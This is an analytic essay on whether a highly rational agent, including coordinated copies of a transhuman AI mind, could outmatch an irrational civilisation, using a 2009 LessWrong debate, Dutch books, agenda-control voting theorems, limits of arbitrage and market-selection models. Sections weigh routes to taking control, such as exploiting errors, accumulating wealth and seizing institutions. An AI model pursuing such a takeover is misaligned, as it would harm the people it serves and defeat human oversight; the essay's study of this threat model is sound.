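# Could a highly rational agent outmatch an irrational civilisation?

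## The question and its terms

The claim that a highly rational agent could outmatch an irrational civilisation is about how much power good reasoning can give. The agent is a single mind, or a small group of minds, that forms accurate beliefs and chooses its actions well. The civilisation is a society of millions or billions of people, with armies, courts, firms and laboratories, that repeatedly makes bad collective decisions. People who find the claim plausible tend to point to humans, who came to dominate stronger and faster animals because they were cleverer, while those who doubt it tend to point to ordinary politics, where the cleverest person in a country hardly ever runs it.

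Both starting points are sound within their limits, but they concern contests of very different sizes, so an argument that holds for a whole species may not hold for one person.

### The argument of 2009

*On the Power of Intelligence and Rationality* (alyssavance, 2009) distinguishes between the power of species, of civilisations, and of individuals or small groups. The post, published on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, accepts that general intelligence gave humans their power over other species. It also accepts that science, with the habits of careful argument that grew up around it, gave some civilisations power over others, though several commenters, including the economist Robin Hanson, disputed this. The post argues that neither point makes rationality the best tool for one person, or a small group, trying to get something done.

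The supporting example is armed force. States long used it to settle their disputes, while a person who tries it on a neighbour ends up in prison. A commenter called Psychohistorian objected that people do use force on their neighbours, and that it works for them as it does for states, so long as nobody stronger punishes them. That seems right, but it helps the original point more than it hurts it, because a person lives inside a civilisation that is stronger than they are, while a species competing with other species does not.

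Another commenter, billswift, gave a more physical reason. Even the cleverest people can work only so many hours and be in only one place at a time, so they can gain significant power only by getting others to work for them, through payment, deceit or coercion.

As evidence, alyssavance cited the Nazi party, which took over Germany within fifteen years although its leaders held plainly false beliefs. This grew into a more general argument in the comments. Nearly all the best basketball players are tall, even though height isn't the only thing that matters. Similarly, if rationality mattered much for personal success, nearly all the most successful people should be unusually rational, and they don't seem to be.

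This inference is weaker than it looks. A commenter called saturn asked how many highly rational people there are, and how many of them would gamble on the kind of success that makes a person famous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand very rational people each have a 1% chance of seizing a country, while a million irrational people each have a 0.01% chance. If they all try, about 10 rational people and 100 irrational people succeed, so ten in every eleven winners are irrational even though rationality made success a hundred times more likely. Looking at winners can show that rationality isn't necessary for winning. Measuring how much it helps would require something like the comparison proposed by another commenter, wedrifid, which was to take 10,000 random people and check whether the more rational ones do better.

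Nick Tarleton stated the modest thesis that survives, and alyssavance endorsed it. Luck or the right narrow skills can bring success without rationality, and many of those skills are hard to replace with rationality. So nobody should expect a sincere effort to reason well to bring overwhelming success in the world at large.

The exchange most relevant to the larger question began when Psychohistorian argued that the Nazis could have gone much further if they had kept their values but fought the war rationally, with less aggression towards Russia and without drawing in the United States. DanArmak replied that superhuman rationality and intelligence, if great enough, could certainly have taken over the world, but was not convinced that a group of sane, intelligent "mere humans" in the same position would have had a high probability of doing so. DanArmak pointed out that the actual regime had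 already done far better than one would expect of humans on average, and asked, "What would you do exactly?"

No reply set out a plan. Psychohistorian made some suggestions, but another commenter noted that invading Russia was Hitler's overriding goal, so a strategy that leaves out the invasion would suit someone with different goals. The challenge has force against ordinary humans because its readers were sane and clever and had more than sixty years of hindsight.

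It has much less force against a superhuman agent. Psychohistorian had guessed that a superintelligence bent on taking over a country would invent a public enemy, spread propaganda and build a cult of the leader. Michael Vassar answered that a mere transhuman might do those things, but a superintelligence would surely do something Psychohistorian hadn't thought of. An anonymous commenter was not so sure, saying that the best method is sometimes one that humans can think of. Either could be right, but an unimagined plan is only a possibility until someone gives a reason to believe that one exists, and saying that a superintelligence would think of something doesn't provide that reason.

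### Rationality, intelligence and power

Much of this disagreement was about the meaning of "rationality". alyssavance used it to mean having accurate beliefs, so shouting at a crowd was neither rational nor irrational. Psychohistorian used it to mean making decisions that advance one's goals, so shouting at a crowd was rational if it was the most effective thing to do. Two people using these different definitions can agree on every fact about a demagogue and still disagree about whether the demagogue's success counts for or against rationality.

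Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that match the world as well as the evidence allows. Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. Academic philosophers make the same distinction, and EA Forum's *Instrumental vs. epistemic rationality* gives "theoretical" and "practical" rationality as alternative names. The two usually go together because, as Clearer Thinking's *What is Rationality?* notes, people with a false picture of the world tend to take actions that lead them away from their goals. But a false belief can sometimes serve a person's goals. alyssavance suggested that a poor liar in a society that persecutes atheists might do best by training themselves to believe in gods that do not exist. A commenter called Roko pointed out that it takes an accurate thinker to discover this, and that a merely stubborn atheist never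 would.

Intelligence is the ability to learn, predict and solve problems. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes that others oppose. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes that his own earlier definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, makes it another name for power. To be useful here, a measure of intelligence has to leave out whether its owner gets their way.

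A transhuman is a mind well above the best human minds in general reasoning, whether an enhanced human or a machine. The definition does not include money, followers or a good speaking voice. One commenter on the 2009 post claimed that a perfect rationalist could imitate any successful demagogue, since knowing everything includes knowing how each sentence will affect a listener. Tarleton replied that knowing what the best speech would do does not mean being able to produce it. The gap between knowing and doing varies with the task. It is smaller for a mind that works by writing messages or computer code than for one that has to win over a stadium crowd.

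A civilisation is irrational on a large scale when, as a whole, it regularly fails to act on what its members know or want. If every farmer in a valley knows that the wells are running dry, but each keeps pumping because the neighbours will pump anyway, the valley as a whole is behaving irrationally even though each farmer may be choosing sensibly. An agent that sees the dry wells may wrongly expect the farmers to be easy to fool, when they are alert but badly coordinated.

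### Why rationality cannot mean winning

In the 2009 thread, DanArmak wrote that rationality equals winning "by definition". Another commenter cited the LessWrong wiki in support, according to which the rational course is to win "whatever the method, whatever the means".

Under that definition, whichever side wins, the agent or the civilisation, was the more rational one. No outcome could count against the claim that the more rational side wins, so the claim doesn't help predict who will win. alyssavance saw the problem and offered a counterexample. If Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong, were serving a life sentence in a Pakistani prison, he would be much more rational than the average person and much less capable of winning. Yudkowsky replied that he would just convince the guards to let him out. DanArmak replied, more seriously, that one has to work with what one is given, and that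 perfect rationality would let the prisoner make the best of it. But making the best of a life sentence is not winning, so DanArmak had in effect given up the definition.

People often mistakenly conclude that a side was irrational because it lost. When somebody brings up a brilliant person who lost, somebody else answers that a truly rational person would have seen it coming. The same mistake can be made about civilisations. A commenter called Emile imagined a 2009 in which the Nazis had won the war and people marvelled at how far the democracies had got despite being so incompetent and irrational. The remedy is to say how rational each side is, and on what evidence, before looking at who won.

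Yudkowsky had a better purpose for the slogan, which *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009) traces to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A being called Omega, which has predicted people's choices correctly 99 times in 100, sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. According to Yudkowsky, the dominant view among philosophers is that the person should take both, because Omega has already filled the boxes and the choice can't change their contents. Yet at Omega's rate of success, people who take both boxes get about $11,000 on average, while people who take only the second get about $990,000. Yudkowsky was criticising people who repeatedly lose like this and take comfort in having been reasonable.

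So the slogan was about a predictable pattern of losses. But a bid to take control of a civilisation happens once, or a few times in history under very different conditions, so there is no long run over which the better method could become apparent. Yudkowsky later regretted the wording, and in 2023 he restated the idea, saying that how much one is currently winning is a check on how rational one can claim to have been. On that reading, winning is evidence of rationality rather than its definition, which is reasonable enough.

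A workable definition of instrumental rationality lets us assess a choice before we know its result. An agent is instrumentally rational to the degree that it picks the available action with the highest expected value. The expected value of an action *a* is the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given that action and U(*o*) is how much the agent values it. The probabilities have to come from epistemically rational beliefs. Otherwise an agent could count as instrumentally rational just by being optimistic, like the owners of the failed trading companies mentioned in the comments under Yudkowsky's post, who might protest that their expected performance had been excellent.

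The same comments contain a bet that shows how such an agent can lose. The bet pays $100 if two dice total less than 5 and loses $10 if they total more than 5. Of the 36 equally likely rolls, 6 win, 26 lose and 4 change nothing, so the bet is worth about $9.44 on average. A rational person who cares only about the money accepts it, even though they will probably lose. A second person, who is no more rational but better informed because they have glimpsed a six on one of the dice, turns it down.

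An agent facing a civilisation is in the same position. Suppose its best plan for taking control has a 2% chance of working and every other plan has less. If control is all it wants, a rational agent will choose the 2% plan and will probably fail. The civilisation can win even with one of its worse responses. Rationality lets an agent choose the best of its options, but those options depend on its resources, information and opponents. An agent with time to spare may be able to turn small gains into better options later. Under this definition either side could win, and we can use facts about the world to judge which is more likely.

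### What counts as outmatching a civilisation

Scott Alexander, another commenter in the 2009 thread, remarked that whether rationality is the best way to get things done depends very much on what the things are. He thought that talk of success in general was either meaningless or a way of smuggling in one's own culture's idea of it. His remark is relevant to a contest with a civilisation because at least three different achievements could be called winning.

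An agent can prosper inside the civilisation. Vassar's example was Benjamin Franklin, who became rich and had distinguished careers in science, letters and politics. His success did not require his society to lose. Most of the people who helped such a person did so gladly, and the courts and markets that made the success possible kept working as before.

An agent can also take over the civilisation's institutions, by election, appointment, purchase or coup. It can then use an army and a treasury that it did not have to build, but it depends on a great many people continuing to follow orders, and they may stop. The hardest achievement is to defeat the civilisation by force, which means destroying or disarming its means of resistance from outside, with weapons and supplies that somebody has to produce. The Nazi party took over Germany's institutions and used them to conquer much of Europe by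 force, but then lost the wider war against the Allies. The case therefore supports different conclusions depending on which achievement a writer has in mind.

To outmatch a civilisation is to get one's way against its organised opposition. Doing well within it, as Franklin did, does not count, however great the success. Taking over institutions does not always count either. A president who can ignore the courts, dismiss the legislature and stay in office against everyone else's resistance has outmatched the civilisation, but winning an election and carrying out a popular programme is not enough. An agent that gathers power in secret has outmatched the civilisation only if it can keep that power once people notice and organise. Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a stricter standard, requiring a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

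People who argue that the agent could outmatch a civilisation often show, quite convincingly, that a clever person could get rich from other people's mistakes, and then conclude that a cleverer one could take over the world. But the ability to get rich this way is little evidence of what would happen when the people losing out began to resist.

### Three test cases

"A highly rational agent" can mean several things, and the answer may well differ between them. Three cases cover most of the range:

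- A lone rational human has ordinary human abilities and uses them without systematic error, and starts with the savings, contacts and legal rights of an ordinary citizen.
- A lone transhuman has the same ordinary starting resources but reasons far better than any human. There is one of it, and it can attend to only so much at once.
- Many coordinated copies of a transhuman mind share the same goals and can act in thousands of places at the same time.

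In all three cases, the opponent is a modern civilisation that is irrational on a large scale but has police forces and armies it can use once it recognises a threat. The human and the lone transhuman differ only in how well they reason. The copies reason as well as the lone transhuman, but there are more of them, so they escape the limit billswift described, of being in one place at a time. If the copies could win where the lone transhuman could not, then much of the success that people credit to rationality would come from numbers and coordination. Some versions of the claim also include an unstated assumption that the agent has a laboratory or a loyal army. Such an agent may win, but it is hard to say how much of the victory its reasoning explains.

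The first question is whether the civilisation's errors are exploitable, meaning that another party can gain from them with the means it has. If they are not, the civilisation's irrationality does not help the agent, which has to rely on its own strength. The second question is how large an advantage in reasoning has to be to make up for having almost no resources, and how long catching up would take. A plan for catching up is only as good as its predictions, so the third question is what the agent can know. The fourth is whether each side can act together, since a divided civilisation may fail to use its greater strength and a group of agents may fall out among themselves. The fifth is what each side wants and how much it will risk, because an agent that could win might have no reason to fight. History can serve as a check on the answers, and AI is the case in which the copies may become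 real.

The lone human starts out unlikely to win, because nobody gave a good answer to DanArmak's challenge in 2009 and the human has far fewer resources than the head of a government. The challenge in its original form doesn't apply to the lone transhuman or the copies, but so far only because nobody can list their options. That is no evidence that any of those options would win.

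## Whether the civilisation's errors can be exploited

An agent that starts with few resources needs something to exploit, most obviously the civilisation's mistakes. An apparent mistake can help the agent only if it really is a mistake and the agent can gain from it at some step.

### Error or disagreement

Yudkowsky gave a talk called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks" at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. He went through common errors of reasoning, then asked why the nation spends millions on football and so little on threats to human survival, and answered that we are crazy.

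A writer covering the event for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society, disagreed. The writer argued that people differ on which threats are existential, and that this is a question for politics because it involves values "beyond the reach of mere rationality". The writer also thought the talk's picture of stupid, irrational humans was far too simple. Nor did the writer see anything wrong with football, since a society that spent all its money on avoiding extinction would lose sight of what it was living for.

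The point about football is weak because nobody had proposed spending all the money. The point about values is better, and the best reply comes from a paper written three years before the talk. Yudkowsky (2006) begins *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* by observing that few people would prefer to destroy the world, and that even greedy corporations and meddling governments need a world to pursue profit or order in. If nearly everyone wants to survive, a society that destroys itself by mistake has failed by its own standards. In the comments under the New Atlantis post, someone who appears to be the critic granted that people make "very poor and senseless decisions, particularly on a societal and global level".

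Still, the reply only shows that people share the goal of survival. Two people who agree exactly on the size of a risk can disagree about how much football to give up to make extinction slightly less likely. So low spending on a danger is poor evidence of irrationality by itself. A false belief about a matter of fact is much better evidence, because no set of values can make it correct. For example, Yudkowsky's talk mentioned that people think homicide kills more people than stomach cancer does, when it kills fewer.

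One practical way to tell an error from a difference in priorities is to ask whether the people who made a decision would want to change it once they knew the relevant facts. A football fan who wanted a new stadium made an error if learning the true odds of a deadly pandemic would horrify them. If they would still want the stadium, they have different priorities from Yudkowsky.

Neglect can leave a society exposed even when it isn't a mistake. A city with an unguarded power station is open to sabotage whether it misjudged the danger or preferred to build a stadium. But the agent's chances then depend on whether it can carry out the sabotage, and calling the city irrational adds nothing to the argument.

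### Sure losses

Philosophers and economists have a stricter way to show that someone has made an error. They find a set of deals that the person would accept one at a time but that together leave the person worse off whatever happens. When the deals are bets, the set is called a Dutch book.

Suppose one ticket pays 100 units if it rains tomorrow, and another pays 100 if it doesn't. Someone who buys both for 60 each spends 120. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer is certain to lose 20, and the seller makes 20 without knowing anything about the weather. The buyer's error is to treat rain and no rain as each 60% likely, when the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

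An ordinary false belief is harder to profit from. Say that the true chance of rain is 30%, and the buyer thinks it is 60% and the chance of a dry day 40%. Those beliefs are wrong but consistent, so no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. A seller who knows the true chance can sell the rain ticket for 60 and make 30 on average, but loses 40 if it rains. Profiting from a false belief therefore takes better knowledge than the other person has, and enough money to survive some bad luck. (How fast a fortune could grow from better beliefs depends on how often such bets come up and how large they can be.)

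Bets can also settle some arguments about whether a person has made an error. One of Yudkowsky's examples was the conjunction fallacy, in which people think a story is more likely when it has more details, although each added detail can only make it less probable. The New Atlantis writer called the example ridiculous. He argued that "plausible" does not mean "probable", and that people sensibly find an event more plausible when they hear a cause for it. The New Atlantis later made the same complaint about cognitive bias research in general, which it said studies "supposed flaws in our ability to reason".

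The critic may be right about what people mean by "plausible", but prices are less ambiguous. If someone will pay 30 for a ticket on "a flood caused by an earthquake" and will sell a ticket on "a flood" for 20, a trader can take both deals and keep 10, because the flood ticket pays the trader the same amount whenever the trader has to pay out on the earthquake ticket. A person who accepts those prices has therefore made an error, while someone who refuses them was only using "plausible" loosely.

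A money pump similarly exploits circular preferences. Suppose somebody prefers an apple to an orange, a pear to an apple, and an orange to a pear, and will pay 1 unit for each swap to a fruit they prefer. They start with an orange, pay 1 to swap it for an apple, pay 1 to swap the apple for a pear, and pay 1 to swap the pear for an orange. They now have an orange again and 3 units less.

The money pump is a good argument that circular preferences are irrational, but a poor way to make money, because it yields 3 units per lap and stops working once the victim notices. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018), a set of lecture slides, mentions two conclusions that economists draw from such arguments. One is that people who can be pumped will go bankrupt and stop mattering to the economy. The other is that we rarely see anyone being pumped, so the preferences that would allow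 it must be rare.

### Sensible voters, inconsistent groups

But a civilisation is a group, and a group can have circular preferences even when none of its members does. Suppose three voters rank options A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them ABC, the second BCA, and the third CAB. A majority then prefers A to B (the first and third voters), B to C (the first and second), and C to A (the second and third).

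If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order can get any result by saving their favoured option for the second vote. To get A, they hold the first vote between B and C. B wins, then loses to A.

Voters who look ahead can upset the agenda setter's plan. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, the first voter can see that A would then lose to C, their last choice. They do better to vote for B, their second choice, which would beat C. But the agenda setter can look ahead too.

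| First vote | Last vote | Result if voters back whichever option they prefer | Result if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Winner against C | C | B |
| B against C | Winner against A | A | C |
| C against A | Winner against B | B | A |

Each option appears once in each of the last two columns. Foresight changes which order the setter needs, but in this small example the setter can still get any result.

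McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved a far more general result. In the model, policies are points on a map, with, for example, the tax rate along one side and the size of the army along the other, and each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. Unless there is a point that no other point can defeat, which hardly ever happens with two or more dimensions, some chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain that a single agenda setter can therefore almost always get any outcome, however extreme, if the setter knows everyone's preferences and people vote for whichever option they prefer at each step.

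The outcome can even be one that every voter dislikes. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the theorem to much more general preferences and noted that agendas can lead to points that are worse for everybody than some alternative. A small example in Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, shows how. There are four policies, and three voters with these rankings:

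- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

The present policy is z and the agenda setter wants w. All three voters prefer z to w, so they would unanimously reject w if she proposed it directly. Instead she first proposes y, which beats z with the support of voters 2 and 3. She then proposes x, which beats y with the support of voters 1 and 2, and finally w, which beats x with the support of voters 1 and 3. Each vote is a fair majority decision, but the sequence leaves all three voters worse off than they were under z.

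The usual reply is that experienced legislators see where a series of votes is heading. In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that foresight does limit the setter if she has to fix the whole agenda in advance. She can then obtain only policies that the present policy does not "cover". One policy covers another if a majority prefers it and everything that would beat it would beat the other one too. Here z covers w, because the only policy that beats z is y, and y also beats w. The best the setter can get is x. (In the cycle of A, B and C nothing covers anything, which is why looking ahead didn't help there.)

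Ali and colleagues found that this protection disappears if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote, provided there are enough rounds and a known deadline. With three rounds to go, she proposes y. The voters can work out that accepting it will eventually lead to w, while rejecting it will lead to x. A majority prefers w to x, so it accepts. The general result requires that, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is some alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition holds if she can attach side payments to a bill. Without a deadline, she has much less power because voters can always reopen the matter.

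Real procedures often limit the agenda setter more than foresight does. Feld and colleagues note that parliaments in the Anglo-American tradition normally include the current policy in the last vote. The setter can then obtain only a policy that beats it head to head, which in the four-policy example leaves her with y, her third choice. They also show that leading a group away from the political centre tends to take an impractically long agenda, or one that jumps wildly back and forth across the map. All of this assumes that the setter knows every voter's preferences and that voters will switch for the smallest improvement.

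These theorems show that sensible people can be exploited as a group. But the gain goes to the person who sets the agenda. A brilliant citizen may see the cycle but can't exploit it until they become the chair or win the chair's trust.

### Why an error may pay nobody

Markets look more promising for an outsider because anyone with money can trade, but that also means the outsider faces competition. Laibson imagines a person who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. In a competitive market, this person still pays only the ordinary price. But if they believe that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows this, the farmer could charge them a fortune.

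The same thing happens to a money pump. Laibson's example is a man called Naif, who has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. On any day he gives everything later half the weight of the present. With *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ for the three days' consumption, his satisfaction as he judges it on day 1 is

ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃),

so he would like to split the last two days evenly. When day 2 comes he judges by ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃ instead, and wants more of it now. He doesn't foresee the change.

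A lone trader can exploit this. On day 1 the trader offers 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 in exchange for Naif's 3, 2 and 1. Naif accepts because the offer evens out the later days, which makes it just as good to him. On day 2 the trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the two remaining amounts, and Naif accepts again. He ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, less on every day than he started with, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit of the original six.

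If several traders compete for Naif's business, the best first offer becomes 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the second trade takes him back to 3, 2 and 1. He is still inconsistent, but no trader has profited from this. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that in competitive equilibrium no series of trades leaves such people with strictly less than they began with. The result holds for a wide class of people whose preferences shift over time, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds that when trading has costs, Dutch books become plausible, but only against people who misjudge how they will behave later. The theorem does not cover the fruit-swapper with circular preferences.

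Competition can stop others from profiting from a person's errors without preventing the harm those errors do to that person. If Naif starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5, free trading again takes him to 3, 2 and 1, which is worse than what he started with by the standards he holds on each day. The same happens to someone who predicts their own behaviour perfectly. The traders break even, so there is no profit for a clever agent to take over.

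Laibson doubts that markets protect people this well. He gives the example of a printer that cost $29.99 but needed about $2,400 of ink over four years of ordinary use, and cites a finding that only 3% of buyers knew the ink price per page when they bought. Confusion about which product is better can also keep prices high. In one model he presents, the mark-up with a million competing firms is still about a third of the mark-up with ten.

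Even so, competition often passes the profit from hidden charges on to other customers. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run, and half the customers each pay $90 a year in fees they didn't foresee. Competing banks cut the advertised price to $55, where they break even, and careful customers pay only that. An honest bank that charges $100 with no hidden fees can't attract the careful customers. If it warns the careless ones, they will learn to avoid the fees and stay with their current banks. A clever person can save $45 a year this way but won't gain power from it.

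Competition protects people from mistakes that many traders can see, but a transhuman who alone saw a mistake would face no rival offers and could act as a monopolist. Yudkowsky similarly says in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that a market can be efficient relative to you and me without being efficient relative to a superintelligence. This seems right to me for trading profits, though the advantage may not last, because large trades move prices and other people can study what the winner is doing.

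### Being right and running out of money

An agent that sees an error may also fail to exploit it if it lacks the money to wait for the correction. In textbook arbitrage, a trader buys something where it is cheap and sells the same thing where it is expensive, without capital or risk. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows that real arbitrage requires capital and carries risk. In its example, two contracts for the same German bonds trade at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits DM6,500 with the exchanges as security. If both prices then move to DM242,500, the trader collects DM5,000.

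But the Frankfurt price may rise to DM250,000 first. The exchange then demands another DM5,000 at once, and a trader who doesn't have it must close the position at a loss, even if the two prices later meet as predicted.

Specialists usually trade with other people's money, so "brains and resources are separated", as Shleifer and Vishny put it. When a strategy loses money, investors who don't understand it may reasonably conclude that the trader is no good and withdraw. Traders can therefore be shortest of money when prices are most wrong and the opportunity is best. A lone transhuman with ordinary savings would have a severe form of this problem, because it would be asking for money from people who can't check its reasoning.

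Some errors can be exploited with little capital. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage* reports that traders with little capital have found overvalued companies and profited by credibly revealing what they knew. If shareholders believe the evidence and sell, the price falls, and the trader needs much less money. An agent that is good at finding and presenting evidence could profit in this way. However, it would have to reveal what it knew each time, and the method works only when other people gain by acting on the evidence.

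### Systems that work badly and stay that way

*Inadequate Equilibria* is largely about why outsiders who notice that a system works badly can so rarely profit from it or repair it. One of Yudkowsky's examples is house prices. When optimists bid up houses in a booming town, sceptics can decline to buy, and existing owners can sell. But an outsider can't bet against a particular house, so prices can stay too high while the sceptics earn nothing. Yudkowsky calls such a market inefficient but inexploitable.

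Yudkowsky also came across something close to a Dutch book against the public. During the 2016 American presidential election, a share paying $1 if Hillary Clinton won cost 60 cents on one prediction market, while a share paying $1 if Donald Trump won cost 20 cents on another. Buying both would have cost 80 cents and almost certainly paid $1. But the first market charged a 10% fee on profits and 5% on withdrawals, and limited each bet to $850. Yudkowsky reckoned that buying the Clinton shares would earn him little more than $30 after tax, and he didn't think it was worth the trouble. The same fees and limits allowed the prices to stay so far apart.

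A system is inadequate, in his terms, when it fails to do some good that it could do at a reasonable price. Suppose that medical researchers need publications and that the people who fund them want prestige. A cheap treatment that would bring neither may go untested for years, even if everyone involved would be glad to see it work. If only the researchers had the wrong incentives, one public-spirited researcher could fix the problem. When the funders have them too, that researcher finds no money, and a public-spirited funder finds no researcher. (The valley with the falling wells is stuck as well, though there the cause is free riding.)

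Someone with a better treatment still has to compete for grants and journal space by the standards the system rewards, against people who are already very good at meeting them. Yudkowsky thought that an individual has better chances where nobody else is competing. He hung more than a hundred bright bulbs in his home to treat his wife's winter depression, and reported that they seemed mostly to work. One household is weak evidence about the treatment, but the example is useful because he did not expect the discovery to make him rich or famous.

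Outsiders can also be wrong about the error itself. One of the book's main examples is the Bank of Japan, whose tight monetary policy Yudkowsky believed had cost the country trillions of dollars. He wrote that real growth reached 2.3% after the policy changed in 2013, whereas output had previously been trending downward. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the Great Recession, and that the trend showed no clear change afterwards. Barnett did not conclude that the old policy was right, but the example no longer supports Yudkowsky's point that a careful amateur could see the bank's mistake and then watch events confirm it. Even by Yudkowsky's account, he couldn't have profited easily from spotting the mistake, because investors understood the issue and Japanese share prices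 rose as soon as the new policy became known.

### From folly to vulnerability

A claim that an agent could exploit a civilisation's errors needs to name a transaction, vote or decision through which the agent would gain. The usual mistake is to leave this out and infer from the errors alone that the civilisation is vulnerable. For example, "The farmers are ruining their own valley, so a clever newcomer could take it over" includes no such step. The claim becomes worth discussing once somebody adds that the newcomer could buy the land with the deepest well before its price reflects the coming shortage, and sell water later. We can then ask whether the newcomer can afford the land, whether a neighbour has had the same idea, and what the farmers will do when a stranger owns the last working well.

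The lone human can expect modest gains at best, because other people can see most of the errors a sensible human would, and many of them have more money. The lone transhuman might find errors that nobody else has noticed and grow rich from them, but it would still need capital or trust to begin, and wealth alone would not give it control of the civilisation. The copies could work on thousands of small errors at once. Because they share the same goals, they would not bid against each other, so they could keep profits that competition among human traders would wipe out.

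## How large an advantage makes up for a weak start

Even an agent that has found errors to exploit starts with far fewer resources than the civilisation it opposes. Even someone with a million dollars owns well under a hundred-millionth of the world's household wealth. Whether better reasoning can close such a gap depends on how much money, material or manpower a given advantage in skill can make up for. Betting, chess and battle each offer a way to estimate this, but people who quote the estimates tend to leave out the assumptions behind them.

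### Growing rich by being right

Suppose Ann and Bob bet on repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, while Bob thinks the coin is fair. Ann has $1 and Bob has $1 million. Before every toss they both bet all their money, divided according to their beliefs, so Ann puts 60% of hers on heads and 40% on tails, and Bob splits his equally. They then share the pot in proportion to what each bet on the side that came up.

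Because Ann's money is negligible beside Bob's, half the pot lies on each side and a winning bet pays double. Her 60 cents on heads becomes $1.20 if the coin lands heads, and her 40 cents on tails becomes 80 cents if it lands tails. Bob's fortune hardly changes, so heads multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's by 1.2 and tails multiplies it by 0.8. The same factors apply once Ann is rich. Her bets then move the odds, but the odds affect both players' winnings equally and cancel out of the ratio.

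Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On average, each toss changes the logarithm of the ratio by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201.

Ann has to make up a factor of a million, and ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8. Dividing that by 0.0201 gives roughly 690 tosses for her to catch up.

The sum above is the relative entropy of Bob's belief, which measures how far his probabilities are from the true ones. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives the general rule for any number of bettors who never change how they bet. If one has a lower relative entropy than all the others, that bettor's share of the wealth approaches 100%. Ann divides her money as the Kelly criterion prescribes, which *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes as the strategy that makes wealth grow fastest.

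The size of Bob's error affects how long Ann takes to catch up far more than her tiny starting fortune does. If she began with a thousandth of his wealth instead of a millionth, she would still need about 340 tosses. If she began with a millionth but Bob believed that heads had a 58% chance, her average gain per toss would fall to about 0.0008, and she would need about 17,000 tosses. His error would be a fifth as large as before, but she would take nearly 25 times as long to catch up, because her average gain varies roughly with the square of his error. At one toss a day, she would catch up in under two years with his original error and in about 46 years with the smaller one.

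These are averages, and luck can outweigh Ann's advantage for a long time. Even against the Bob who thinks the coin is fair, she has nearly a one in five chance of being further behind after 100 tosses than when she started. She also has to estimate the odds accurately. If she believed that the coin landed heads 70% of the time, she would slowly lose ground to Bob, even though she had noticed that the coin favours heads and he hadn't. Her belief would be as far from the truth as his, but a bettor loses slightly more by being overconfident than by being equally underconfident.

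Bob loses for years because he never suspects that the coin is biased. Suppose instead that he starts out 99% sure that the coin is fair, allows a 1% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and updates correctly after each toss. Ann's wealth can then never grow by more than a factor of 100 relative to his. After any series of tosses, each player's wealth has grown in proportion to the probability they gave that series in advance, and Bob gave every possible series at least a hundredth of the probability that Ann gave it. Even this small doubt would keep her from ever having more than a ten-thousandth of his wealth.

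Ann also has living expenses. If she spends 3% of her money between tosses while Bob spends 1% of his, the difference cancels her whole advantage over the Bob who thinks the coin is fair. Poor people generally have to spend a larger share of what they own, so this problem is worst for the agent with the weakest start.

### Whether markets weed out irrational traders

Economists have long argued about whether real markets produce anything like Ann's victory. Milton Friedman suggested that people who trade on false beliefs tend to buy high and sell low, and so lose their money to people who know better. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) traces this "market selection hypothesis" to him and largely confirms it for complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible outcome.

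Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006, had reached similar conclusions for traders who are equally patient. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* explains that in Blume and Easley's version, the beliefs of all the surviving traders converge on the truth. Equal patience matters for the same reason that Ann's spending did, because a patient trader with less accurate beliefs can outlast an impatient expert by saving more.

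Irrational traders do better in other models. Bradford De Long and colleagues argued in 1990 that traders with mistaken beliefs can earn higher returns on average than sensible ones. The mistaken traders make prices unpredictable, which deters sensible traders, and then earn a reward for bearing the risk they created. In 2006 Leonid Kogan and colleagues added that irrational traders can keep influencing prices even after losing nearly all their wealth.

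New people also keep arriving with money to lose. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality*, this is enough to make market selection fail, because the people who set prices today got rich by being right in the past, and those who are closest to the truth now will only get rich later. In a related result, *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) finds that an investor who puts everything into one asset is less likely to survive a crash than one who spreads the risk, but that some of these investors always survive because there are many of them and they hold different assets.

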